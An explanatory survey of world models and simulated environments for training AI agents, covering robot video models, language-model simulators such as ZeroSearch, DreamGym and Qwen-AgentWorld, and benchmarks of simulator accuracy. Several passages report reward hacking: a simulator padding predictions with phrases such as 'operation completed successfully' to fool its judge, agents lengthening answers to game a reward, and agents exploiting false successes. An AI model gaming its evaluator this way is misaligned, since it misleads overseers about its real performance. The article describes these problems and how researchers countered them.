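*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of video models on robot tasks. AI judges rated the clips and agreed with human experts on more than 85 per cent of a held-out sample. Chen and colleagues had six models generate 1,750 clips each and compared the clips with a simulator's response to the same actions. The table gives the range across models.

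| Error | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An object changes shape, size, material or colour | Yang and colleagues | consistency score of 10 to 92 out of 100 |
| An object vanishes or turns into another after something hides it | Yang and colleagues | consistency score of 42 to 100 out of 100 |
| Objects fall, slide or bounce in impossible ways | Yang and colleagues | physics score of 7 to 26 out of 100 |
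| The clip shows success when the action should fail | Yang and colleagues | 13 to 87% of cases |
| The picture is poor, the motion jerky, or the robot arm blurred, broken or missing | Chen and colleagues | 4 to 17% of clips |

False success is the most dangerous of these errors for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. The models that can serve as training environments, those that take raw robot commands, still showed success in 51 to 87 per cent of these cases. A likely cause is that robot recordings contain few failures. Further training on successful recordings made one model much better at showing normal tasks but raised its false success rate from 51 to 77 per cent.

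Real failures are slow to collect, so *FailureGen* (2026) generates new clips by transferring the motion from recorded failures into different scenes. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained with such clips found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on real data alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models followed actions less accurately when the actions differed from expert demonstrations. The average error in the gripper's path grew by 1 to 3.5 centimetres, which is enough to miss a small object.

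Contact forces are harder to check, because a video doesn't record them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a clip can show a successful grasp without the forces that would make it work. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) therefore measures contact indirectly, by extracting the actions from a clip and carrying them out in a physics simulator. In clips of a human hand putting an object on a plate, the extracted actions made contact with the object in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the video model, but lifted it in only 20 to 75 per cent. In one clip, the object rose although the fingers only touched it.

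Clips of robot arms did worse, partly because the models bent the arms into impossible shapes. Actions extracted from clips made by NVIDIA's Cosmos model succeeded 5 per cent of the time on average across eight tasks, and 49 per cent after fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations per task. The extraction method was not the main problem, since it reproduced the result of real robot videos 96 per cent of the time. The generated clips had nearly perfect scores on a standard test of how plausible a video looks.

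Adding a sense of touch may help. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes a system that generates touch signals along with the video and screens both before it recovers any actions.

### Rebuilding the scene instead

A physics simulator calculates contact between objects, so an object can't rise unless something lifts it. World Labs bases its approach to robot training on physics simulation. In July 2026 it described a system from SceniX, a robot simulation company it had just acquired. The system captures a real task, including the robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physics and camera angle to create thousands of versions for the policy to practise in.

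World Labs claims that robots trained with its system learned complex tasks with no real-world training data and then ran reliably for hours on physical hardware. It also claims that tests in the simulation predict which policies will do better in reality. The claim about training data applies only to the policy, since the system uses recorded demonstrations to build the simulation.

*RoboWM-Bench* provides independent evidence that a rebuilt scene can be accurate. It reports replaying 140 real robot attempts, half of them failures, in rebuilt scenes, and every one ended as it had in reality. Yet Jiang and colleagues' policies succeeded in only 9 per cent of real attempts when trained on raw simulation. Their simulator used stock backgrounds and was not designed to look like the real room, so the low success rate may be due to the images rather than the physics.

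The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off between simulation, which supplies actions a robot can carry out but looks less realistic, and generated video, which looks realistic but has inferred actions and unchecked physics. Grounded-Dreamer takes its images from video and its physics from simulation. This works only where the simulator is accurate. World Labs acknowledges that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain and that simple models don't fully capture how cables and packaging bend.

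## Language models that act as the environment

Much of what an agent sees when it uses software is text or can easily be converted to text. A terminal prints characters, and a web page can be reduced to a list of headings, links and buttons. A language model can therefore simulate a website or a search engine, much as a video model simulates a robot's workspace. It has also learned a great deal about websites, shell commands and search results in pretraining, before it is trained to simulate them.

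One step of practice with a language-model simulator works like this:

1. The agent writes an action, such as a click, a search query or a shell command.
2. A program adds the action to the simulator's prompt, which also describes the environment, lists the permitted actions and contains everything that has happened so far.
3. The simulator reasons about what the action would do and writes the environment's response, such as the next page or an error message.
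4. The program passes the response to the agent, without the reasoning.

After the last action, a rule or a language model sets the reward. A rule can compare the agent's answer with a known correct one. For tasks with many acceptable outcomes, such as rearranging a calendar, a language model usually reads the whole rollout and decides whether the agent succeeded.

In symbols, the simulator f predicts the next observation as

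ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ)

where c is the description of the environment, and o and a are the observations and actions so far. Dreamer 3 keeps a compressed memory of the past, but here the transcript is the memory. If the agent deletes a file with its third action and lists the folder twenty actions later, the simulator has to find the deletion in the transcript. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) proposes a more explicit record. Its system, Trace2Env, reconstructs a "worldbook" of the environment from recorded interactions and carries the consequences of each action forward in a persistent state.

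Developers also have to decide how much the simulator should write. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these simulators, points out that a web page can run to thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few elements on it. Some simulators therefore write only the change, and a program applies it to the previous page. The survey also reports that the amount of training data a simulator needs depends on the environment. Simulators of simple text games stop improving after about 20,000 recorded rollouts, but a simulator of WebShop was still improving at 70,000, and one for a large collection of software tools was still improving at 160,000.

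At the other extreme, the response can be a single number. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model predicts the score that a research agent's solution would get, so nobody has to run the solution. The agent then maximises the predicted score, which may differ from the real one.

### ZeroSearch

An agent may send hundreds of thousands of queries while learning to use a search engine, and commercial search engines charge for them. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced Google with a language model while training agents to answer factual questions.

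To build a simulated search engine, Sun and colleagues first let a language model answer questions with a real one and saved its queries and the documents it retrieved. The language model then labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" otherwise. They fine-tuned the simulator, also a language model, on these pairs of queries and documents with the label in the prompt, so they could later control the quality of its documents by changing one word. The prompt also contains the agent's question and the correct answer, because a small model may not know the answer itself. For each query, the simulator writes five documents of about 30 words each.

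The probability of noisy documents rises during training, from p_start to p_end:

p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1)/3

Here i is the current training step and m is the total number of steps. Halfway through training, 4^(i/m) is 2, so the probability has made only a third of its total change. The agent first learns to search with good results and has to handle bad ones later.

A rule sets the reward at twice the number of words that the agent's answer shares with the correct one, divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is "Beijing", an agent that writes "Beijing" gets 1, and one that writes a nine-word sentence containing "Beijing" gets 0.2. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because an earlier reward had led the agent to write very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one.

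The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions for an agent with 3 billion weights. Every agent used Google in the test.

| Search engine during training | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with 3 billion weights | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Simulator with 7 billion weights | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Simulator with 14 billion weights | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% | |

Without any training, the agent scored 8.8 per cent. Training with the largest simulator beat training with Google for all six agents, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The rising share of noisy documents explains much of this advantage. When Sun and colleagues fixed that share at half, the agent in the table scored 32.6 per cent, about the same as with Google.

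### Simia

ZeroSearch still needed a real search engine to produce its fine-tuning data. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini without fine-tuning. Its system, Simia, gives o4-mini the tool descriptions, the response format, the interaction so far and one example rollout. The same model decides at the end whether the agent succeeded.

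The tests of Simia used OfficeBench, a set of tasks in programs such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks that use one program and was tested on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Imitating 76 recorded rollouts | 35.3% | 16.4% |
| Imitating rollouts that language models wrote | 57.8% | 27.3% |
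| The same, then practice in the real programs | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| The same, then practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

For the third row, language models expanded the 76 recorded rollouts into about 30,000 written examples, generating the user, the agent and the software's responses together. These examples produced a much larger gain than either kind of practice.

The advantage of simulated over real practice may come from the error messages. When the agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator reported that the meeting overlapped with the lunch break, and the agent changed its plan. This is only one example, and the advantage is small. The percentages fit test sets of about 50 tasks each, which would make the advantage two or three tasks per set.

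### How DreamGym works

DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues at Meta introduced in November 2025, trains a simulator on recorded interactions and also uses it to invent new tasks. The simulator works with cleaned-up text, so for a shopping site, for example, it lists products and buttons and leaves out the page's code.

The simulator predicts a response from the task, the history and several similar past steps. A separate network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the stored steps whose lists point in the direction closest to that of the current step's list. If the agent clicks on a shoe size, the program might retrieve earlier clicks on shoe sizes, which show what such a page usually contains. The store begins with real recordings, and DreamGym adds generated steps to it during training, so errors in those steps could influence later predictions.

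The simulator's training data are recorded steps to which a stronger language model has added an explanation of why the action led to the next state. The loss for one step is

L = −log P(R* | s, a, H, D) − log P(s′ | s, a, R*, H, D)

where R* is the explanation, s the state, a the action, s′ the next state, H the history and D the retrieved steps. The first term teaches the simulator to produce the explanation, and the second teaches it to produce the next state given that explanation. The formula has no separate term for the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

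DreamGym selects tasks by the variance of their rewards. If an agent attempts a task n times, the task's value is

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and r̄ is the average. With eight attempts, a task that the agent completes four times has a value of 0.25, one that it completes once has a value of about 0.11, and one that it always or never completes has a value of 0. The simulator writes harder variations of the tasks with the highest values. Chen and colleagues limit the share of invented tasks so that training doesn't drift too far from the original ones.

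They removed each part of DreamGym in turn and measured the agent's success rate:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without retrieved steps | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without invented tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Without reasoning before each prediction | 55.8% | 7.3% |

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The test used 165 of its tasks, so the difference between 13.3 and 7.3 per cent amounts to ten tasks. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated 100 generated rollouts. Removing the history made the responses less consistent, and removing the reasoning made them less informative and less accurate.

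### DreamGym's results

The table compares agents trained on 80,000 real transitions, agents trained in the simulator alone, and agents trained in the simulator and then on 5,000 real transitions. It also includes agents that only imitated 20,000 recorded transitions. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Environment and agent | Imitation | GRPO, real | GRPO, simulator | GRPO, simulator then real | PPO, real | PPO, simulator | PPO, simulator then real |
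|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3B | 32.0 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 35.1 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 32.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3B | 61.7 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 68.0 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 71.8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
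| WebArena, Llama 3B | 6.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena, Llama 8B | 5.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen 7B | 7.3 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

On WebShop, agents trained with GRPO in the simulator scored within three points of those trained with GRPO in the real environment, and one scored slightly higher. On ALFWorld, the simulator-trained agents scored 3 to 9 points lower and, on average, no better than agents trained by imitation.

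In the abstract, Chen and colleagues state that DreamGym beats all baselines on WebArena by over 30 per cent. This must be a relative gain, because DreamGym's success rates are 9 to 15 per cent, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the best alternative, an absolute gain of 3 to 7 points. The main text describes success rates above 30 per cent, which the results contradict. The real-environment baseline was weak. Chen and colleagues could run only four WebArena sessions at a time, some attempts didn't execute properly, and WebArena's own checker misjudged some tasks. These problems make WebArena a poor test of whether simulated experience is as good as real experience, though they are good reasons to want a simulator.

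DreamGym's simulator was built from 3,600 recorded rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena, although the results table lists its real data as zero. At about ten steps each, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions per environment, or about half to two thirds of what the baseline used. The recordings for WebShop and ALFWorld include demonstrations by people or expert programs, and many of those for WebArena came from the best agents on its public leaderboard. DreamGym may need fewer recordings, since an agent trained in the simulator passed 50 per cent on WebShop with only 10,000 recorded transitions.

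Simulated practice followed by real practice produced more impressive results. On WebShop, GRPO agents that practiced in simulation and then trained on 5,000 real transitions beat those trained on 80,000 real transitions by 6 to 10 points. Across WebShop and ALFWorld with both algorithms, the combination did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee like MBPO's. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards up to 1, no return can exceed 100, but the penalty for next-state errors is 39,600 times the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless that share is below 0.25 per cent in every situation.

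### Tasks of the right difficulty

DreamGym uses difficulty to choose which tasks are worth varying. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains the task-writing model itself to write tasks of a certain difficulty. This model writes complete tasks, each with a way to check the answer, rather than predicting what happens after each action.

The agent attempts a batch of tasks and completes a fraction p̂ of them. The task writer's reward is

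R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from one half. The writer then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a high reward. The agent trains on the same tasks with GRPO, so the writer has to keep making them harder.

The target success rate of one half follows from the policy gradient. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and rewards are 1 or 0, the average squared size of its update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which has its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. DreamGym's variance estimates the same quantity from a handful of attempts, so the two methods favour the same tasks.

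GenEnv's agent at first completed 14 per cent of the generated tasks, and its success rate then stayed between about 40 and 60 per cent for most of training. The answers that the tasks required became 49 per cent longer over the first six rounds. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, scored on single steps | 14.2 | 54.5 |
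| BFCL (calling software functions) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (using software tools) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (questions that need several facts) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 14.3 | 16.6 |

The ALFWorld figure can't be compared with DreamGym's because Guo and colleagues split each chore into steps and scored each step on its own. An agent can choose many steps correctly and still fail to finish the chore.

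A better test of the method compares it with other sources of tasks on BFCL. An agent trained with GenEnv scored 12.3 per cent higher than one whose task writer never learned to adjust the difficulty. It also scored 0.458, compared with 0.438 for an agent trained on 3.3 times as much data that the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The difficulty of the training tasks therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of data, though the second gap is small.

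### Training Qwen-AgentWorld

Simia used a general-purpose model as it was, and DreamGym trained one simulator per environment on a few thousand rollouts. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, introduced simulators trained on more than 10 million real rollouts from seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, terminals, programming, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The simulators represent screens as text. There are two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion weights, and training has three stages:

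1. The model learns to predict recorded responses, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Many responses only repeat the request, so the training loss ignores 95 per cent of the tokens in the most repetitive ones. The model still reads them as context.
2. The model learns to reason before it predicts. Another language model wrote three attempts at each prediction, a judge picked the best, and the Qwen Team discarded weak winners. This left 7,094 examples.
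3. Reinforcement learning improves the predictions. A language model compares each prediction with the real response and scores it for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. For some examples, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The two signals have weights of 9 to 1.

In the third stage, the simulator learned to exploit its judge by adding phrases to its predictions such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The Qwen Team responded by showing the judge only the predicted response, without the reasoning, and by requiring an exact match wherever the real output is predictable. The program's checks also help, because such phrases don't affect them.

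A reward based on a Turing test worked less well. In this test, a judge had to say whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. When a prediction is nearly identical to the real response, there is no right answer, so the reward mostly adds noise.

The larger version had the highest average score on the team's own benchmark of simulation accuracy, although it was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4.

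### Practice inside Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team used the larger simulator to train agents for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files, scheduling and code. The simulator had not been trained on any OpenClaw data. The team started from a small number of real OpenClaw sessions and wrote 4,000 variations, each with a starting state, a request and a checklist for judging the result. The table gives the agent's scores on two tests.

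| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Using a general-purpose model as the simulator brought almost no benefit, which suggests that the special training was necessary. Simia did well with a general-purpose model, but its tasks were simpler and its comparison was smaller.

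#### Control instructions

A developer can tell a language-model simulator in plain words how to behave. One instruction describes a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large software package has to download normally and then fail while unpacking. In the tool-use experiments, instructions made the simulator return occasional errors, leave out intermediate results or split long answers over several pages. Agents rarely meet some of these problems in ordinary practice.

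The Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with and without such instructions. It tested both versions on real software with Tool Decathlon, a benchmark that covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, a benchmark of 127 multi-step tasks.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulated, without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulated, with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

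Simulated practice without the instructions was nearly useless, and slightly harmful on Tool Decathlon. With the instructions, the agent gained 3.7 points on Tool Decathlon and 12.3 on MCPMark. The Tool Decathlon gain is only four of 108 tasks, so it could be dismissed as small, but the MCPMark gain is too large for that.

The instructions make the environment harder, but they also specify how the simulator should respond at each turn and what the final state must be for the agent to succeed. The Qwen Team attribute the failure of uncontrolled practice to a simulator that had too little information about the situation to respond faithfully. The gain could therefore come from harder tasks, better-informed responses or both, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

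#### Invented worlds

For web search, the Qwen Team went further and had the simulator return results from worlds that don't exist. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 invented but consistent facts. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands and fictional models. A program queries the database for an answer, and a language model writes a question that has that answer. The agent can't know the answer in advance, so it has to search, and false facts about a fictional world should do less damage to its knowledge of the real one.

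The simulator's instructions also forbid it from revealing a complete answer in a search result, so the agent has to open several pages and combine their information. The agent was tested on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve collecting information from the real web into a table. The score depends on how many of the table's cells are correct and how many are missing.

| Agent | Before | After practice in invented worlds |
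|---|---|---|
| 35 billion weights | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 397 billion weights | 70.1 | 74.0 |

An agent that trained with a live search engine for the same 60 steps reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the smaller agent in invented worlds. The comparison doesn't show which agent would do better with longer training. Only the agent in invented worlds opened more pages as training went on.

Synthetic environments may not need a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search environments that a program generates entirely from rules, with fictional worlds and articles built from templates. Agents trained in them improved on real search tasks and often did better on newer benchmarks than agents trained on real data.

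#### Learning to predict as training for the agent

The Qwen Team also trained the 35-billion-weight agent itself to predict environments' responses, without practice in choosing actions. This gave it most of the WideSearch gain it got from training in invented worlds, raising its score from 33.4 to 46.2. Its score also rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a terminal, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. Learning to predict video had a similar effect on Dreamer 4.

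The agent's written reasoning suggests why. Its predictions of what a command would do were right 78 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent. In one task, the agent worked out that a mail server would reject a message before it checked the setting that the agent had planned to change, so the agent changed a different one.

### When simulated practice beats real practice

ZeroSearch, Simia and Qwen-AgentWorld all report a simulated environment that trained a better agent than the real one. In each case, the simulator did something the real environment didn't. ZeroSearch made its documents worse on a schedule, Simia explained the agent's mistakes, and Qwen-AgentWorld held back answers. A more faithful simulator would have lost these advantages. The results show that an environment designed for teaching can train a better agent than one that isn't, but they are weak evidence on whether generated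 responses are as good as real ones.

Developers could give real environments some of the same features. A program could shorten Google's search results, or a language model could add an explanation to a real error message. None of the three comparisons includes an agent trained this way, so it is unclear how much of the advantage requires a simulated environment.

The simulators also brought in outside knowledge. ZeroSearch's simulator had the correct answer in its prompt. On OfficeBench's two-program tasks, o4-mini, which served as the simulator, scores 86 per cent, while the agent scored 58 per cent before practice. Some of the agent's improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge.

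In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the actual WebShop program with a public language-model simulator of it, without these extras. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B in each. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The table gives success rates on 200 test tasks after different numbers of updates.

| Where the agent practised | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
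|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real WebShop | 37.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| Simulator | 29.5 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| A random half in each | 33.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Real for 30 updates, then a random half in each | 37.0 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Real for 30 updates, then a growing real share | 37.0 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The simulator alone was 3.5 points behind after 60 updates, 24.5 points behind after 90, and 7 points behind at the end, so a comparison that stops early can be badly misleading. The best schedules began with real practice and then mixed real and simulated practice, using 40 per cent fewer real tasks than real practice alone. Their lead is uncertain, because the top-scoring schedule jumped 16 points between the last two measurements. Still, DreamGym's best results also came from combining simulated and real practice, although in the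 opposite order.

The simulator's most common mistake was to report a success when the purchase would have failed. In a sample of 1,024 rollouts, this happened 37 times after 30 updates and 131 times after 75, an increase that shows model exploitation developing. The opposite mistake stayed at 8 to 12. Simulated rewards were a large part of the problem. When Mao and colleagues continued training one agent with simulated pages but real rewards, it reached 60 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the rewards were simulated too.

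GRPO spreads these mistakes across a group of attempts. Suppose the simulator reports four successes in eight attempts, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If one of the successes is false, the correct advantages are about −0.77 for that attempt and the four failures, and 1.29 for the three real successes, so one wrong label changes the advantage of all eight attempts. If all eight attempts are false successes, the advantages are 0 with or without the mistakes, so the mistakes don't affect what the agent learns. Groups with a mixture of successes and failures are most at risk, and these are also the groups DreamGym selects for new tasks.

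Mao and colleagues checked only some of the simulated results against the real shop. A small classifier estimates the probability that each attempt would really succeed, and a program uses these estimates to calculate how much checking each group of attempts would change its advantages. For the four groups out of sixteen with the largest expected change, the agent's actions are replayed in the real shop and the rewards corrected. After 75 updates in the simulator and 45 more with these checks, the agent succeeded on 61.0 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent when the program chose the groups at random. The classifier had been trained on 13,248 attempts already replayed in the real shop.

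## How accurate language-model simulators are, and environments written as code

When an agent cancels an order, the shop's software sends a reply and updates its records. A language-model simulator has to get both right, but the agent sees only the reply, so an error in the simulated records can stay hidden until a later step depends on them.

### Scoring the reply and the records separately

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They ran an agent in each of 191 small programs that imitate services such as investment records or phone logins, and saved every tool call with the program's data before and after it. The benchmark consists of 400 of these calls, from 167 programs.

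For each call, a model receives the complete data before the call, the call itself and the code that carries it out. It writes the reply and a list of changes to the data, and a program applies the list to the old data. The answer gets two scores:

- Reply match is 1 if the predicted reply is identical to the real one, and 0 otherwise.
- State match is 1 if the resulting data are identical to the real data after the call, and 0 otherwise.

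This is easier than a simulator's usual job because every question starts from correct data. A simulator normally has to work out the current state from a long transcript that includes its own earlier mistakes, which leads to compounding error.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning. State match was at least 97 per cent on calls that changed nothing. On the 300 calls that changed something, it ranged from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23 per cent for Qwen3.5. The table shows the range across the seven models on the benchmark and on a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes.

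| Changes made by the call | State match, 400 calls | State match, 1,300 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the 400-call benchmark has only four to six calls at certain numbers of changes, so a single call can move a score by 17 to 25 points. Scores on the larger set are more reliable but still imprecise. For example, Gemini's 39 per cent at two changes has a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 49.

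In the larger set, accuracy falls steeply from the first change onwards, although the paper describes a "cliff" at about five changes. The seven models averaged 68 per cent with one change. If they had an independent 68 per cent chance of getting each change right, they would get two changes right 46 per cent of the time and five right 14 per cent. The actual averages were 35 and 4 per cent.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of change. All six models whose answers Liu and colleagues discuss correctly predicted the effects of a call that blocks ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, because the ten changes follow one pattern. The models did much worse when a call also created a new record as a side effect, such as a log entry when someone returns equipment. In failed predictions for calls with three or more changes, they left out new records of this kind 68 to 79 per cent of the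 time.

Exact matching is also somewhat unfair because some values depend on the time the code runs. Between 23 and 28 per cent of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved such a value. Counting all of these as correct would raise GPT-5.4's state match on those calls only from 19 to 42 per cent.

Extended reasoning helped little. With it, the models' predictions matched the correct state on 19 to 25 per cent of calls that changed something. DeepSeek improved from 10 to 19 per cent, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 23 per cent.

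### Correct replies that hide wrong records

If a simulator's reply is correct, the agent cannot tell that the simulator has recorded the wrong state. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Liu and colleagues report that 50 to 64 per cent of state failures on calls with three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their detailed results imply a higher share for some models. GLM-5 gave the right reply on 198 of these 250 calls but the right state on only 42, so at least 156 of its 208 state failures, or 75 per cent, came with a correct reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had fewer state failures with a correct reply, mainly because they often left out the formatting around a message, so few of their replies matched exactly.

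One such call checks a one-time passcode in a phone login system. A correct passcode changes five pieces of data.

| | DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified status | missed | right | missed |
| Time of verification | missed | 34 seconds off | missed |
| Login attempt | right | right | missed |
| Passcode marked as used | right | right | missed |
| Session | right | right | missed |
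| Reply to the agent | right | right | wrong |

Qwen3.5's error would rarely matter, but the error shared by DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 could ruin the rest of a rollout. Suppose the agent's next action requires a verified user. The action succeeds in the real program but fails in the simulator, where the records still list the user as unverified. Retrying the passcode would fail too, because the records list it as already used. If the reward depends on the final records, training would penalise an agent that did everything right. If it depends on the replies, the agent could earn a reward for a change that was never made to the records.

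In other cases, the models followed their general knowledge instead of the code and data in front of them. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, which the real program accepted. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. On another call, DeepSeek refused to complete a task, saying it was "already completed", although its prompt listed the task as in progress.

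### Judging how similar a response is

*Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced a different test, AgentWorldBench, with 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment. The Qwen Team took the samples from recordings of strong agents working through established benchmarks. A simulator receives the real history up to some point and predicts the environment's next response. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of the five criteria used in training Qwen-AgentWorld. The average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

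The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.7, which corresponds to about 3.3 on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The best score for search was only 37.8, compared with 70.1 for software tools and 68.5 for programming. A simulated search engine has to supply facts from a web that keeps changing, and the models scored lowest on facts among the five dimensions.

These numbers are more useful for comparing simulators than for judging how accurate any one of them is. The three judges the Qwen Team tried ranked the models almost identically (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), but GPT-5.2 consistently gave lower scores than the other two.

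GPT-5.4 looks much better on this test than on EnvSimBench, where it got the state right on 23 per cent of the calls that changed something. This is partly because the judge gives partial credit, while a single wrong value makes an exact match fail. The judge also accepts any plausible value for details that nobody could predict, such as a process number or a timestamp.

The more important reason is that the judge reads only the response. In the passcode example, DeepSeek's reply was correct, so it would get a full score even though the user was still unverified. The mistake wouldn't lower later scores either, because every sample starts from the real history.

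Judged similarity is the better measure for a simulated search engine, since a search normally changes no records. State match is more relevant for an agent that books, pays and deletes, though it penalizes timestamp differences too heavily.

### Training a simulator to track changes

Giving the simulator the current state and the tool's code at every step saves it from having to infer them, but doesn't prevent all errors. The models in EnvSimBench had both when they failed.

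Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, on 6,230 examples of calls from other programs. It got the state right on 27 per cent of the calls that changed something, compared with 23 per cent for the best of the seven large models, but on only 2 per cent of calls with five changes. A version trained only on calls that change data had a slightly higher overall state match (47.5 per cent, compared with 45.3), but it never gave the right reply when a call failed or changed nothing.

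### Keeping a record outside the model

Trace2Env, the system described in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, stores the state outside the language model. It is meant for cases where developers have recordings of an environment but can't run it. A language model first turns the recordings into a worldbook, which lists the possible actions and the facts to keep track of, with examples and general rules. Each step of a simulation then works like this:

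1. The simulator looks up the relevant parts of the worldbook, the saved facts about the current rollout and its earlier steps.
2. It proposes a reply and a list of changes to the saved facts.
3. A program tries the changes on a copy of the facts and rejects them if they break the worldbook's rules.
4. If the changes pass, the program saves them and sends the reply to the agent.

When an agent deletes a file, the terminal usually prints nothing, so the transcript may contain no sign that the command worked. Trace2Env records the deletion when it happens, so the simulator doesn't have to infer it later.

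With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env raised the average score for single predictions from 69.5 to 75.9 across seven environments, under AgentWorldBench's scoring. Most of the gain came from the worldbook, since pasting it into an ordinary prompt raised the score to 74.4.

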